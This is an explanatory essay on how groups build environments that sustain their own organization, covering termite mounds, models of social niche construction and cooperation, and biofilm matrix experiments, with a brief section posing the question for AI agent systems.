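# Niche construction by collectives: how groups build environments that keep them organized

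## What does it mean for a group to build the conditions that keep it organized?

In niche construction, organisms change their environment in ways that alter the natural selection acting on them or on others. Groups build some of the largest structures produced this way. *The Longevity of Colonies of Fungus-Growing Termites* (Wisselink, Aanen and van ’t Padje, 2020) describes the mounds of *Macrotermes*, a genus of termites that farm a fungus for food. A mound can reach 10 meters high and more than 15 meters across. Workers mix soil with clay and saliva to make a hard outer wall, which protects the colony from predators and from drying out. They continually repair the wall because rain keeps wearing it down.

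The mound can far outlast any colony in it. These termites cannot replace a dead king or queen, so a colony lives for about 20 years at most, yet one mound of the species *Macrotermes falciger* has existed for at least 2,200 years. A single colony doesn't live long enough to build a mound of the largest size, and Wisselink and colleagues think a succession of colonies, sometimes of different species, moved into and built on what earlier ones had left. The termites also depend heavily on the structure. According to *Revisiting stigmergy in light of multi-functional, biogenic, termite structures as communication channel*, bees or ants could survive for some time without a nest, but termites in the open would soon face drying out and predators.

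### What later generations inherit

Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, credit the Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee with the term niche construction and the related idea of ecological inheritance, the changed environment that earlier builders leave to later generations. A young beaver inherits genes from its parents and may also inherit a dam, a lodge and a pond. Unlike genes, the pond can pass to animals unrelated to the builders, as an old termite mound does when another species moves in.

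Everything an organism does changes its surroundings a little, so niche construction needs a threshold. Laland and colleagues use three criteria from earlier work by Matthews and others. First, an organism must significantly modify environmental conditions. Second, the modification must influence the selection pressures on a recipient, which may be the builder or another species. Third, a recipient population must evolve in response. The first two criteria are enough for niche construction, and meeting the third as well makes it evolution by niche construction. Laland and colleagues concede that for many familiar examples, such as nests and burrows, nobody has yet shown that the building affected the evolution of the builder or any other species.

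Biologists also disagree about how broadly to define niche construction. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, notes that many authors reserve the term for traits that evolved because they improve the environment for their bearer, which excludes incidental by-products. The broader definition is more useful here because by-products can also change selection. Under that definition, though, we learn very little about something by calling it niche construction.

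*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, Kulish and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation to test an extreme case in which only the environment is inherited. The local environment generates units of two types, A and B, at random, and neither type reproduces. Each new unit changes its surroundings in a way that makes its own type more likely to appear. At regular intervals the program removes all the units, leaving only their changes to the environment. The type with the stronger effect on its surroundings can still come to predominate, which shows that a modified environment can carry the effects of selection forward without inheritance from parent to offspring. The simulation is a proof of concept built with the origin of life in mind, and its units have no roles and do not coordinate.

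### Lewontin's two equations

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin had prepared the ground for this. In the view that Lewontin opposed, the environment sets a problem and organisms evolve toward a solution, much as a locksmith files a key to fit an existing lock. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, write that view as a pair of equations. O stands for the state of the organism, E for the state of the environment, and d/dt for the rate at which each changes over time:

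dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

How organisms evolve depends on what they already are and on their environment. The environment changes according to its own laws, those of climate and geology for instance, whatever the organisms do. Levins and Lewontin then change the second equation:

dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

The only difference is the O in the second line, but it changes how one has to reason. Under the first pair, one could work out the history of the environment and then ask how organisms responded to it. Under the second pair the two histories have to be worked out together, because each step in one alters the next step in the other. Levins and Lewontin illustrate this with the sea lion, whose ancestors were land carnivores. At first the water was a marginal habitat that made marginal demands. A slight change in the animal made water a larger part of its life, which strengthened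 selection on the shape of its limbs, which made its life more aquatic again. (The sea lion's ancestors did not build the sea, of course. E here means the environment as the animal actually meets it, and moving into a new place changes that too.)

Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, point out that Lewontin saw value in the older scheme, which left O out of the second equation. He thought this omission had made much of modern biology possible but had since become an obstacle. The coupled equations predict nothing until someone specifies f and g for a particular case.

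Tanaka, Godfrey-Smith and Kerr (2021), in *The dual landscape model of adaptation and niche construction*, do so for bacteria that break down a toxin. P, which takes the place of O, is a bacterium's ability to break the toxin down, from 0 to 1. E is the quality of the surroundings, also from 0 (most toxic) to 1 (clean). The fitness of a bacterium is

w(1 − cP)(1 − (1 − E)(1 − P)m)

where c is the cost of the ability, m is the harm that a cell without it suffers in the most toxic surroundings, and w is a scaling constant. Take the values that Tanaka and colleagues use for their plots: w = 2, c = 0.2 and m = 0.5. A cell with the full ability then has a fitness of 1.6 wherever it lives. A cell with none has a fitness of 1 + E, so it scores 1.0 in the most toxic surroundings and 2.0 in clean ones. Breaking down the toxin pays as long as E is below 0.6. Above that, the cells that do nothing come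 out ahead.

Because toxin keeps arriving from outside, the system settles between the two extremes. With the inflow and cleaning rates from the same plots, it settles at roughly P = 0.33 and E = 0.63, a population of mediocre cleaners in a moderately clean place. Clean surroundings benefit every cell but weaken selection for cleaning, so judging by the benefit alone would give the wrong direction of selection.

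### The four links of the loop

The toxin model concerns single cells. The cases that matter here involve a collective, meaning a group treated as a unit, together with the members that compose it. Its collective organization is the lasting pattern of cooperation, roles and coordination among those members. For a collective to build the conditions that keep it organized, four things have to hold:

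- The members jointly change their surroundings.
- The change lasts, or somebody keeps rebuilding it.
- In the changed surroundings, organized groups do better than loose groups or loners.
- The groups that do better go on building.

A feedback loop forms when organized groups build a structure that favors organized groups, and those groups then maintain or rebuild it.

Earthworms are only a partial example. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, their almost aquatic physiology is poorly suited to dry land, but burrowing worms change the structure of the soil and leave behind a layer of mucus, creating a moist, nutrient-rich environment where they can thrive. Many worms work the same ground, and the changes remain after a worm has moved on. But the soil benefits any worm living in it, and nothing in the account suggests that a coordinated group would benefit more than the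 same number of worms acting independently. The account therefore gives no reason to expect selection for organization among earthworms.

A structure helps organized groups if they do better with it than without it, but it favors their organization only if it widens their lead over loose groups or loners. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a member of an organized group and a loner each raise four offspring without a shelter and six with one. The shelter helps both equally, so it doesn't favor organization. If the loner raised only four and a half with the shelter, the group member would lead by one and a half offspring, and the shelter would favor organization. Researchers who measure only the organized group, before and after it has the shelter, cannot tell these two cases apart.

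For example, Wisselink and colleagues suggest that termites may reuse old mounds because new colonies seek them out, or because colonies settle at random and survive more often where a mound already stands. Better survival would be good evidence that mounds help colonies, but it wouldn't show whether mounds favor colony life over some looser arrangement, because the comparison is only between colonies with and without mounds.

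When a structure does favor organized groups, the reason may be that it changes how members interact. It can alter the effective game they play with each other (their social niche), or it can make cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, which biologists call assortment.

### Who keeps building?

Building takes effort, and often anyone can use the result. A free-rider is a member or outsider that uses a shared structure without helping to build it, such as a cell that breaks down no toxin but lives among cells that do. *Explaining workers' inactivity in social colonies from first principles* traces to Mancur Olson the general argument that when benefits are shared, an individual can do better by not contributing, provided the others still let it take part. Chisholm, Connelly and colleagues (2018) explain in *The role of pleiotropy in the evolutionary maintenance of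 positive niche construction* that when free-riders avoid this effort, the constructed niche may degrade without upkeep and the builders can go extinct.

One solution is for the builders to keep enough of the benefit for themselves. In the toxin model, m also measures how much they keep, because it sets how much worse off a cell without the ability is in foul surroundings. In *Pleiotropy allows the evolutionary maintenance of positive niche construction*, the Extended Evolutionary Synthesis research program gives the example of social spiders, where the builders and their offspring can monopolize the web.

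A related difficulty arises when a benefit is delayed and produced by many individuals. Papale and colleagues report an argument by the philosopher Kim Sterelny about animals that eat leaf litter. Together these animals change their habitat, but the effect on any one animal's success is too remote for selection to favor eating litter because of it. They may keep changing the habitat anyway, simply by feeding. This upkeep does not depend on the habitat having favored the animals that provide it, so it does not complete the feedback loop between the group and its environment.

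### Engineering and damage

Ecologists have a related concept, ecosystem engineering. Broadly, it includes any physical change that organisms make to an environment. The University of St Andrews defines it more precisely as a change to physical surroundings that affects the supply of resources or the flow of energy in an ecosystem. A beaver that floods a valley is an ecosystem engineer even if the flood doesn't alter selection. If the pond changes which beavers survive and breed, the beaver is also a niche constructor. Laland and colleagues think the pond does change this, and that it affects selection on traits from social behavior to vulnerability to disease. The loop also requires the pond to give organized groups of beavers an advantage over beavers that are less organized.

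Organisms can also damage their surroundings. Levins and Lewontin observe that white pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, and hardwoods take over. In *Environmentally Mediated Social Dilemmas*, Estrela, Libby and colleagues (2018) sort the effects organisms have on their surroundings into four kinds, mainly with microbes in mind. An organism can enrich its surroundings by producing something useful, or detoxify them by removing something harmful. It can also deplete them by using up something that others need, or pollute them by producing something harmful. Bacteria that excrete lactic acid, for example, can make their surroundings too acidic for their own growth.

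Pollution and depletion also alter selection, so they count as niche construction under the broad definition. They usually break the loop at its last step, because the builders are no longer there to build. But fouled ground could still favor organized groups if they coped with it and loners did not. The test must therefore be whether organized groups gain an advantage over the alternatives, regardless of whether the change looks like an improvement.

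### The question for AI agents

AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a task by taking actions step by step, can also work in groups and write things that later runs will use. The code around an AI model is its harness, which supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and links to other agents. The harness includes orchestration code, which determines which agent acts, when, and on what information. A memory store holds notes, records or skills that agents save for later runs, and a role definition is a written description of what one agent in a group must do and answer for. When agents write these things themselves, they change the environment in which later agents work, and the changes can last. It is not yet known whether what they write gives organized groups an advantage over a single agent or a loose collection of agents, and whether the groups that gain the advantage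 then maintain what they wrote. These questions are harder to answer because of the evaluator, the test, judge or person whose verdict determines which version of an agent system is kept. If the evaluator rewards group work, or if engineers restore the group structure after every run, the organization may depend on outside support, called a scaffold. It would then remain to be shown that the system could come to persist without a scaffold, a change called endogenization.

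## How can selection on individuals favor structures that make cooperation pay?

Biologists usually explain cooperation by pointing out that the cooperators live among relatives, keep meeting the same partners, or can choose whom to deal with. Each of these circumstances makes help more likely to go to another helper. These explanations leave open why the organisms live in circumstances that reward helping, when they could have ended up in ones that reward free-riding.

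Ryan, Powers and Watson (2015) argue in *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* that competition between groups can't explain how structures that make cooperation pay originated. Groups can evolve as units only if they differ in ways that affect their success and new groups resemble the groups they came from. In early groups free-riders multiply, so the mix of members changes over a group's lifetime and its successors don't resemble it. Something has to hold free-riding down before groups can become units of selection, so their success as units can't explain where it came from.

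Selection on individuals also seems unlikely to produce structures that support cooperation, because within a group it favors free-riders. The biologist John Maynard Smith asked how evolution could have produced higher levels of organization at all, when selfishness at the lower level should counteract every step toward them.

Ryan and colleagues argue that individuals can inherit traits that change their own social circumstances, and that such a trait can spread together with the cooperation it permits. They call this process social niche construction.

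### The game that individuals actually play

Suppose two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects. Four letters stand for the payoffs, which we can think of as effects on the number of offspring:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for cooperating | R | S |
| Payoff for defecting | T | P |

The payoffs R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0 define a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a cooperator, defecting earns 1.5 and cooperating earns 1. Against a defector, defecting earns 0 and cooperating loses 0.5. Defecting gives the higher payoff in both cases, although two cooperators do better than two defectors.

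Now add assortment. With probability a, an individual meets a partner that behaves as it does, and with probability 1 − a it meets a random member of the population. R and P stay as they were, but the other two payoffs change:

S becomes S + a(R − S)

T becomes T + a(P − T)

With assortment, a cooperator surrounded by defectors sometimes meets another cooperator and earns R instead of S, and a defector surrounded by cooperators sometimes meets another defector and earns P instead of T. Selection is the same whether individuals assort and play for the old payoffs or mix at random and play for the new ones, which is why Ryan and colleagues speak of an effective game.

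| Assortment | Effective S | Effective T | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | Defecting |
| a = 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | Defecting |
| a = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Cooperating |

Cooperation becomes the better choice against either kind of partner once S rises above P and T falls below R. In this example, both happen at a = 1/3. At a = 0.2 the cooperators' disadvantage is smaller than before, but selection still removes them.

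In this example, assortment changes who receives the benefits of cooperation but does not itself change the total payoff. If half the population cooperates, cooperators average 0.4 and defectors 0.6 at a = 0.2, while cooperators average 0.625 and defectors 0.375 at a = 0.5. The population average is 0.5 in both cases because S + T happens to equal R + P. The average rises only later, as cooperators become more common.

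Punishment changes the game differently, by lowering T and leaving S unchanged. If punishment cut T from 1.5 to 0.8, cooperating would be the best reply to a cooperator, but a lone cooperator among defectors would still lose 0.5. Cooperation could then persist once common, but it would have trouble spreading while rare.

### How the two traits spread together

In a population of cells that drift apart after dividing and mostly defect, a mutation could make some cells stickier, so that they tend to stay near their own descendants. Sticky cells would then interact more often with cells like themselves. If some of them also cooperate, the benefits fall largely on other cooperators, and cooperation can increase among the sticky cells while it keeps dying out among the cells that drift. The cooperating sticky cells leave more offspring, which inherit both traits. Stickiness becomes more common,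 so more cells live where cooperation is advantageous, and the cycle repeats.

Ryan and colleagues emphasize that selection favors the structural trait only indirectly. The trait spreads because its bearers tend to be cooperators and because cooperation is advantageous in the setting that the trait creates. The two traits depend on each other, since cooperation would collapse without the structure and the structure would bring no advantage without cooperation.

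Ryan (2016), in *The Evolution of Biological Individuality by Social Niche Construction*, contrasts the structural trait with a signal of cooperativeness, which a free-rider can fake. A cell that gives off the signs of living among relatives but mixes at random gains nothing, because the advantage depends on which cells its behavior actually affects.

As members of a group become more alike and share the same fate, fewer differences remain within the group for selection to act on, and more of the differences lie between groups. New groups also come to resemble old ones. Selection among groups can then begin as a side effect of changes that spread because they benefited individuals.

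Ryan and colleagues list many possible cases, from worker policing in insects to fungi that refuse to fuse with strangers. For most of these, they offer the process as a plausible history, without direct evidence that it happened. One example compares two sea anemones with a common ancestor. *Anthopleura sola* lives alone and its offspring disperse, so its neighbors are unlikely to be close relatives. *Anthopleura elegantissima* grows as a colony of clones that share resources with each other and fight other colonies. Ryan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a tendency for offspring to stay put could have changed the game between neighbors.

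### A model in which group size evolves

*The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it* (Powers, Penn and Watson, 2011) models the argument by simulating 1,000 asexual individuals, each with two genes. One gene determines whether the individual cooperates by producing something that its whole group shares. The other sets the number of founders in the group it joins, from 1 to 40.

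Individuals with the same size gene form groups, and chance determines how many cooperators each group gets. The groups grow for five generations, then everyone disperses into a common pool and new groups form. This cycle runs 6,000 times. Between cycles, 1% of the individuals mutate. Nine in ten mutations raise or lower the size gene by one, and the rest switch the individual's behavior.

A cooperator provides a benefit b to itself and its partner at a cost c, and two cooperators split the cost. Powers and colleagues set c at 1 and compared two values of b:

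| | With a cooperator | With a selfish partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, b = 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Selfish individual, b = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cooperator, b = 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Selfish individual, b = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

A benefit of 0.9 gives a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a group where half the members cooperate, a cooperator gains 0.15 on average and a selfish member gains 0.45, so the share of cooperators falls within every mixed group. But groups with more cooperators grow faster and add more individuals to the pool, so cooperation can increase overall if groups differ enough from one another.

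With fewer founders, groups differ more. If a share p of the founders cooperate and each group has z founders, the variance between new groups is p(1 − p)/z. At z = 1 the difference is as large as it can be, since every group descends from a single individual and consists of one type, apart from later mutations. Set the baseline growth rate to zero, for simplicity. A cooperating founder then has about 5.4 descendants after five generations, while a selfish founder has one. (Founding size 1 doesn't mean a solitary life. The descendants live together until the group disperses.)

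Powers and colleagues started the Prisoner's Dilemma runs with 20 founders per group and no cooperators. By the end, the average group had about one founder, and nearly everyone cooperated except for new mutants. Group size affected success only through how much cooperation members encountered, so no other advantage of small groups could explain the result.

### Two conditions

In a control version, individuals still formed groups according to their size gene, but the program drew the group members' behavior from the whole population. Cooperation still did better in small groups. At the next round, though, the extra cooperators went to groups of every size. Founding size didn't change significantly, and cooperation didn't increase.

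The control breaks the statistical association between the two genes (linkage disequilibrium). That association can build up only if individuals tend to live in the structure their own genes produce. So the first condition is that builders must experience what they build, or at least experience it more than others do.

In models where individuals can drop and form social ties, players who can leave groups full of defectors may bring about cooperation throughout the population, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), a review of public goods games. The effect disappears when changes in ties are decoupled from the evolution of strategies. In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, Civilini (2023) lets the game itself evolve alongside the strategies, and clusters of similar players also strengthen cooperation in that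 model.

Selection on a trait that shapes social surroundings depends on how cooperative its bearers' surroundings are compared with everyone else's. Powers (2010), in *Social Niche Construction*, points out that selection would oppose a trait that made only other individuals' surroundings more cooperative. By the same reasoning, selection could favor a trait that made only other individuals' surroundings less cooperative. Powers argues that any selection on structure that comes from social behavior must be toward more cooperation. For a trait of this kind, that is true only of the bearers relative to the rest, and cooperation in the whole population could fall.

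Reputation can also help keep the benefits of cooperation among cooperators. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) models people who help according to reputation and whose behavior changes a public resource. A richer environment increases the temptation to defect, much as clean surroundings weakened selection for cleaning in the toxin model, but it also increases the relative advantage of a norm that punishes selectively. If the environment is sensitive enough to behavior, cooperation restores it, and the restored environment favors further cooperation. Below that threshold of sensitivity, whether cooperation lasts can depend heavily on its initial level.

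The second condition is that different structures must select for different levels of cooperation. Powers and colleagues tested this by fixing the founding size and measuring how much cooperation survived at each value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reducing the number of founders made no difference to cooperation above about six. Groups founded by 19 individuals supported no more cooperation than groups founded by 20, so a mutant that preferred 19 had no advantage.

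So selection explains only the last part of the fall from 20 founders to 1. At first the size gene drifted by chance, toward both larger and smaller sizes. When mutants with a founding size of five or less happened to appear, they took over quickly. Powers and colleagues accept that cooperative groups might never evolve from a much larger starting size, even though everyone would be better off in such groups.

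### Why it helps if cooperation already pays a little

With a benefit of 1.1, a lone cooperator gains slightly, because its own share of the benefit exceeds the cost. This makes the interaction a Snowdrift game, in which cooperators do better than selfish individuals when cooperators are rare and worse when they are common, so neither type disappears. Powers and colleagues began these runs with cooperators making up about one-sixth of the population, the level that groups of 20 sustained.

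Founding size again fell to nearly 1, but this time it fell from the start. In the Snowdrift game, enough cooperators remain for selection to favor each small reduction in founding size. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection removes nearly all the cooperators, and with them the differences between groups that could have rewarded a slightly smaller size. By the variance formula, with 20 founders and one cooperator in six, the variance between groups is about 0.007. If only one individual in 200 cooperated, it would be about 0.00025, some 28 times smaller.

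The contrast sharpened when Powers and colleagues gave larger groups a direct advantage, such as better defense against predators. Without cooperation, this advantage would favor groups of 20 or more. In the Snowdrift game, founding size still fell and cooperation still rose. Neither happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because drift couldn't reduce founding size against selection for larger groups. By the end of the runs, the association between the genes for founding size and cooperation was 0.62 in the Snowdrift game and 0.12 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

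Powers and colleagues therefore suggest that evolution might proceed in two stages. Cooperation that already slightly benefits those who cooperate could drive the evolution of small, closely related groups, which could then support cooperation that requires more sacrifice. They don't simulate the second stage, but the idea is attractive because it doesn't require an unlikely jump at the start.

Ryan found a similar contrast in a different model. Unlike groups in the Powers model, which all dissolve into the common pool, Ryan's groups reproduce by founding new groups with a sample of their own cells. A gene controls the size of the sample. In a typical Prisoner's Dilemma run, the sample began at 128 cells and cooperation was rare. Cooperation rose sharply as the sample shrank from 64 cells to 32, and eventually single cells founded new groups. In the Snowdrift game, cooperation rose gradually.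 Over the same runs, selection shifted from the level of cells to the level of groups, an outcome on which the argument about origins depends.

Both thresholds depend on how the simulations were set up. When Ryan fixed the sample size and let the program run much longer, samples of 128 could also support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ryan also chose starting sizes at which change would occur in a reasonable time, since selection in very large samples is too weak to overcome drift. Powers and colleagues likewise make no claims for their exact numbers. The more general finding is that small changes in structure get a much better start where cooperation is already present.

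Experiments on yeast provide some support. Yeast cells secrete an enzyme, invertase, that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars outside the cell, where neighbors can take them up. Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011), in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast as a Model for the Origin of Undifferentiated Multicellularity*, changed enzyme secretion and the attachment between cells. Clumps grew in conditions where single cells could not, and they competed better against cheaters that made no invertase.

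In a later experiment, reported in *Improved use of a public good selects for the evolution of undifferentiated multicellularity* (Koschwanez, Foster and Murray, 2013), the same team let yeast evolve in low sucrose. Of 12 successful clones, 11 formed clumps because their cells failed to separate fully, and 10 made more invertase. None took up sucrose whole, although the team had shown that this also worked in engineered cells. So dependence on a shared product can select for living in groups. It is less clear that clumping spread by the indirect route in the models, because clumped cells capture more of the sugar they release, which helps them immediately whether or not there are cheaters to exclude.

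### When the structure itself costs something

In the founding-size model, individuals give up nothing to live in small groups, so there is no building work for anyone to avoid. But a burrow, or the matrix that bacteria secrete, is itself a public good, so individuals can free-ride on those who build it. Powers describes the matrix as both a shared product and something that shapes who lives with whom.

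*Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction* points out that if free-riders drive the builders extinct, they also lose the part of the niche that the builders made. It notes that laboratory cultures are well mixed, so whatever one cell builds reaches all the others, whereas natural populations are spread out in space.

*The evolution of niche construction in social species* (Borger, Czuppon and Dammhahn, 2026) simulates builders that share small patches, modeled on animals such as burying beetles, several of which may bury the same mouse carcass and lay their eggs in it. Each of the 5,000 individuals inherits a number x, the share of its energy that it spends on improving the patch, and spends the rest on reproduction. Every generation starts with fresh patches, so there is no ecological inheritance. Offspring scatter at random, so neighbors are rarely close relatives, and nobody punishes free-riders.

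In the main runs a patch starts at 0 and the ideal value is 0.9. The fitness score of an individual is

(1 − (0.9 − X)²)(1 − x²)

where X is the combined effort of everyone on the patch. The first factor is the quality of the patch, and the second is the energy left for reproduction. Squaring x makes the cost mild, because the first bit of effort costs almost nothing.

At this mild cost, building evolved in groups of every size, and complete free-riding did not. In larger groups, each member invested less, but total investment was higher. Borger and colleagues numerically calculated a stable level of 0.23 per member in groups of three. The formula can also be solved exactly for these values, with each member of a group of n investing 0.9/(n + 1).

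| Group size | Effort per member | Total effort | Fitness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

The simulated populations tended to settle somewhat below these levels of effort.

Borger and colleagues argue that competition between patches keeps free-riders from taking over. A free-rider does better than its neighbors, but everyone on its patch does worse than individuals on patches without free-riders. For example, in a group of three with one complete free-rider and two members who invest the usual amount, the formula gives the free-rider a score of about 0.80 and the other two about 0.76 each, while members of ordinary groups score 0.90.

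But there is a simpler explanation for the same figures. The free-rider scores 0.80 because it has left its own patch in poor condition. Contributing the usual share would take about 5% of its energy and raise the quality of the patch from 0.80 to 0.95. It would do better to build, whatever the effect on its neighbors and even if they were unrelated to it. Ryan gives a general rule: if a contribution produces a total benefit b, shared equally among n individuals including the contributor, then contributing can persist without assortment when b/n exceeds what the contributor gives up. Borger's builders are in much the same position as cooperators in the Snowdrift game.

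The two explanations are compatible, but the simpler one makes it easier to see when building should fail. Borger and colleagues also tried a larger penalty for building, x instead of x². Building then evolved only when the patch started far from its ideal value, at a distance of at least 0.42 in their mathematical analysis. Patches still competed, but a little effort no longer brought a net benefit to the individual who made it unless the patch was in very poor condition.

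Even at the mild cost, sharing reduces effort. Members of a group of three each invest 0.23, but the group would score highest if each invested about 0.27. This slight free-riding lowers the score only a little, from a possible 0.92 to 0.90.

In the formula, building gives group members an advantage over loners, as the feedback loop requires. Without building, every individual scores 0.19, whether alone or in a group. With building, a lone individual scores 0.64 and a member of a group of five scores 0.96. However, the formula leaves out the harm from crowding, and five families sharing one mouse might well go hungry. Borger and colleagues also fixed the group size in each run, so selection could not act on this advantage to favor living in groups.

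## Does a biofilm's matrix favor the cells that build it?

Many bacteria behave much like the hypothetical sticky cells in the last section. They settle on a surface, divide, and secrete a slimy material, the matrix, which binds them to each other and to the surface. The resulting community is a biofilm, such as dental plaque or the slime on a rock in a pond. Some mutants make no matrix, so biologists can mix these free-riders with builders and compare how many descendants each type leaves.

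### What the matrix contains and what it costs

The matrix is a mixture of polysaccharides (long chains of sugars), proteins, lipids and DNA. According to *Mechanisms of antimicrobial resistance in biofilms*, it can make up more than 90% of a biofilm's mass, and its composition varies with the species and the conditions. Much of the research uses *Vibrio cholerae*, the bacterium that causes cholera. *The role of filamentous matrix molecules in shaping the architecture* estimates that one polysaccharide makes up as much as half of its matrix by mass. Proteins hold the rest together. Absalon, Van Dellen and Watnick (2011), in *A Communal Bacterial Adhesin Anchors Biofilm and Bystander Cells to Surfaces*, found that the protein RbmA strengthens the attachments between cells, while another protein, Bap1, collects on the surface and anchors the biofilm there.

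Burroughs Wellcome Fund's *CASI Awardees Investigate Nature's Smallest Social Cheaters* describes an experiment by Jung-Shen Benny Tai, a researcher at Yale, who grew one batch of bacteria that made the matrix's adhesion molecules and another that did not. The producers grew much more slowly. The matrix favors its builders only if it more than makes up for that lost growth.

### Holding relatives together

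When a cell divides inside a matrix, its daughters stay close by, which increases assortment.

Some of the matrix also stays with the cells that make it. In *Privatization of Biofilm Matrix in Structurally Heterogeneous Biofilms*, Otto, Martin and colleagues (2020) grew floating films of the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* on liquid. The cells were genetically identical, but at any moment only some had their matrix genes switched on. When shaken with glass sand, films more than a day old broke into loose cells and tough clumps, and the clumps contained more of the cells that were making matrix. Otto and colleagues call this partial privatization, meaning that producers keep a larger share of a common product than their neighbors get.

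In *V. cholerae*, a cell's attachment to the matrix depends partly on what the cell itself has made. *Surface remodeling and inversion of cell-matrix interactions underlie community recognition and dispersal* reports that the main polysaccharide doesn't attract cells. A cell attaches through polysaccharide on its own surface and through links that Bap1 forms, so a cell that makes no polysaccharide lacks one of these attachments.

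Cells that don't build the matrix can still benefit from it, though. According to *In situ proteolysis of the Vibrio cholerae matrix protein RbmA*, enzymes in the biofilm cut RbmA into a fragment that can bind cells without the polysaccharide. Absalon and colleagues also found that the film of Bap1 on a surface recruits free-swimming cells that did not help make it.

### Keeping food from escaping

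*V. cholerae* feeds on chitin, the hard material in the shells of crabs and insects. It secretes enzymes that break chitin into soluble sugars outside the cell, where any neighbor can absorb them. Drescher, Nadell and colleagues (2014), in *Solutions to the Public Goods Dilemma in Bacterial Biofilms*, mixed normal cells with mutants that lacked the two main enzyme genes. In shaken flasks of chitin flakes, the enzyme producers' share fell whenever they started as more than a fifth of the population. They grew about 4% more slowly than the mutants. At that rate, the ratio of producers to mutants halves every 25 mutant generations.

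In still water the producers gained when they were rare and lost when they were common. Even starting the cells about 350 micrometers apart didn't protect them. The sugars could spread through the whole chamber in under five hours, and the experiment ran for 180. (Distance may work better for the matrix itself. Tai's group found that the farther free-riders were from producers, the less use they could make of the producers' adhesion molecules.)

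Drescher and colleagues then gave both strains a mutation that makes cells secrete extra matrix. In the resulting thick biofilms, the enzyme producers outcompeted the other strain from every starting frequency. A mathematical model helps explain why, since going from one layer of cells to five cuts the amount of sugar that escapes by a factor of 100,000. Tightly packed cells absorb nearly all of the sugar on its way out, so in this model the matrix retains sugar mainly by adding layers of cells.

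This competition shows that a matrix can favor cells that secrete enzymes, but since both strains made the extra matrix, it doesn't show that a matrix favors the cells that build it. Better evidence for that comes from some runs with the ordinary strains, in which mutants that overproduced matrix arose spontaneously among the enzyme producers. These mutants formed thick biofilms and spread.

Flowing water can also favor the enzyme producers, even in thin biofilms. When Drescher and colleagues ran water over the chitin at speeds a sinking particle might experience in the sea, the producers again won from every starting frequency. The current carried off the sugars before more distant cells could use them. Only some wild strains carry the mutations that lead to thick biofilms, and Drescher and colleagues suspect that thick biofilms have drawbacks, such as making it harder for cells to leave.

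A cell can also keep part of a product instead of secreting all of it. In the model in *Partial privatization and cooperation in biofilms*, this favors cooperation overall but reduces how much slow diffusion contributes to it. When diffusion is slow, most of what a cell secretes goes to relatives next to it, and whatever the cell keeps can't reach them.

### Keeping others out

In *Extracellular matrix structure governs invasion resistance in bacterial biofilms* (2015), Nadell and colleagues tested whether newcomers can get into an established *V. cholerae* biofilm. Cells that could not swim never got in, even when they were the same strain as the residents. Swimming cells could settle and grow on the outside, but flowing liquid easily removed them. The matrix protein RbmA kept them out of the interior, and both the protein and the protection it gave stayed close to the cell lineages that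 made it.

The barrier excludes even identical cells, so it favors cells that are already inside, whether they are builders or free-riders. Builders benefit because they were there first and their daughters are born behind the barrier, but a builder that arrives late gets no benefit.

Yan, Nadell and colleagues (2017), in *Extracellular-matrix-mediated osmotic pressure drives Vibrio cholerae biofilm expansion and cheater exclusion*, tested what makes the barrier work by exposing biofilms to swimming mutants that made no polysaccharide. In biofilms with RbmA, the number of invaders had dropped to less than a third by a depth of 3 micrometers. In biofilms without RbmA, the cells sat farther apart, and invaders got more than 30 micrometers deep. Yan and colleagues then added dextran, a large sugar molecule that draws water out of the matrix. The biofilms without RbmA shrank and became resistant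 to invasion. Dextran did not change invasion of the biofilms with RbmA, which suggests that dextran worked by packing the cells more tightly and not by slowing the swimmers.

The matrix can also keep out newcomers by trapping viruses that its builders did not make. Bond, Vidakovic and colleagues (2021), in *Matrix-trapped viruses can prevent invasion of bacterial biofilms by colonizing cells*, studied *Escherichia coli* biofilms whose outer layer traps a virus that kills bacteria. The cells inside are protected from the virus, but it can stop new cells from colonizing the biofilm.

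### Builders and free-riders on the same plate

Yan and colleagues also put builders in direct competition with non-builders. The builders were a mutant strain that always secretes large amounts of matrix, and the non-builders were the same strain without a gene needed to make the polysaccharide. Neither strain could swim.

The two strains grew on agar, a gel that holds water and nutrients. The builders' secreted polymers stay in the colony and draw in water by osmosis. The water brings nutrients with it, and the colony swells. A gel with less agar is softer and releases water more easily. Colonies of builders were about three times as wide on 0.6% agar as on 1.5% agar, while the agar concentration made no difference to the width of non-builder colonies.

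To separate swelling from growth, Yan and colleagues floated grown colonies on liquid overnight. At 4 °C, where the cells hardly divide, the builders' colonies widened by 16% through swelling. At 37 °C, where the cells could also grow, the builders' colonies widened by 38%. Colonies of non-builders did not widen at either temperature.

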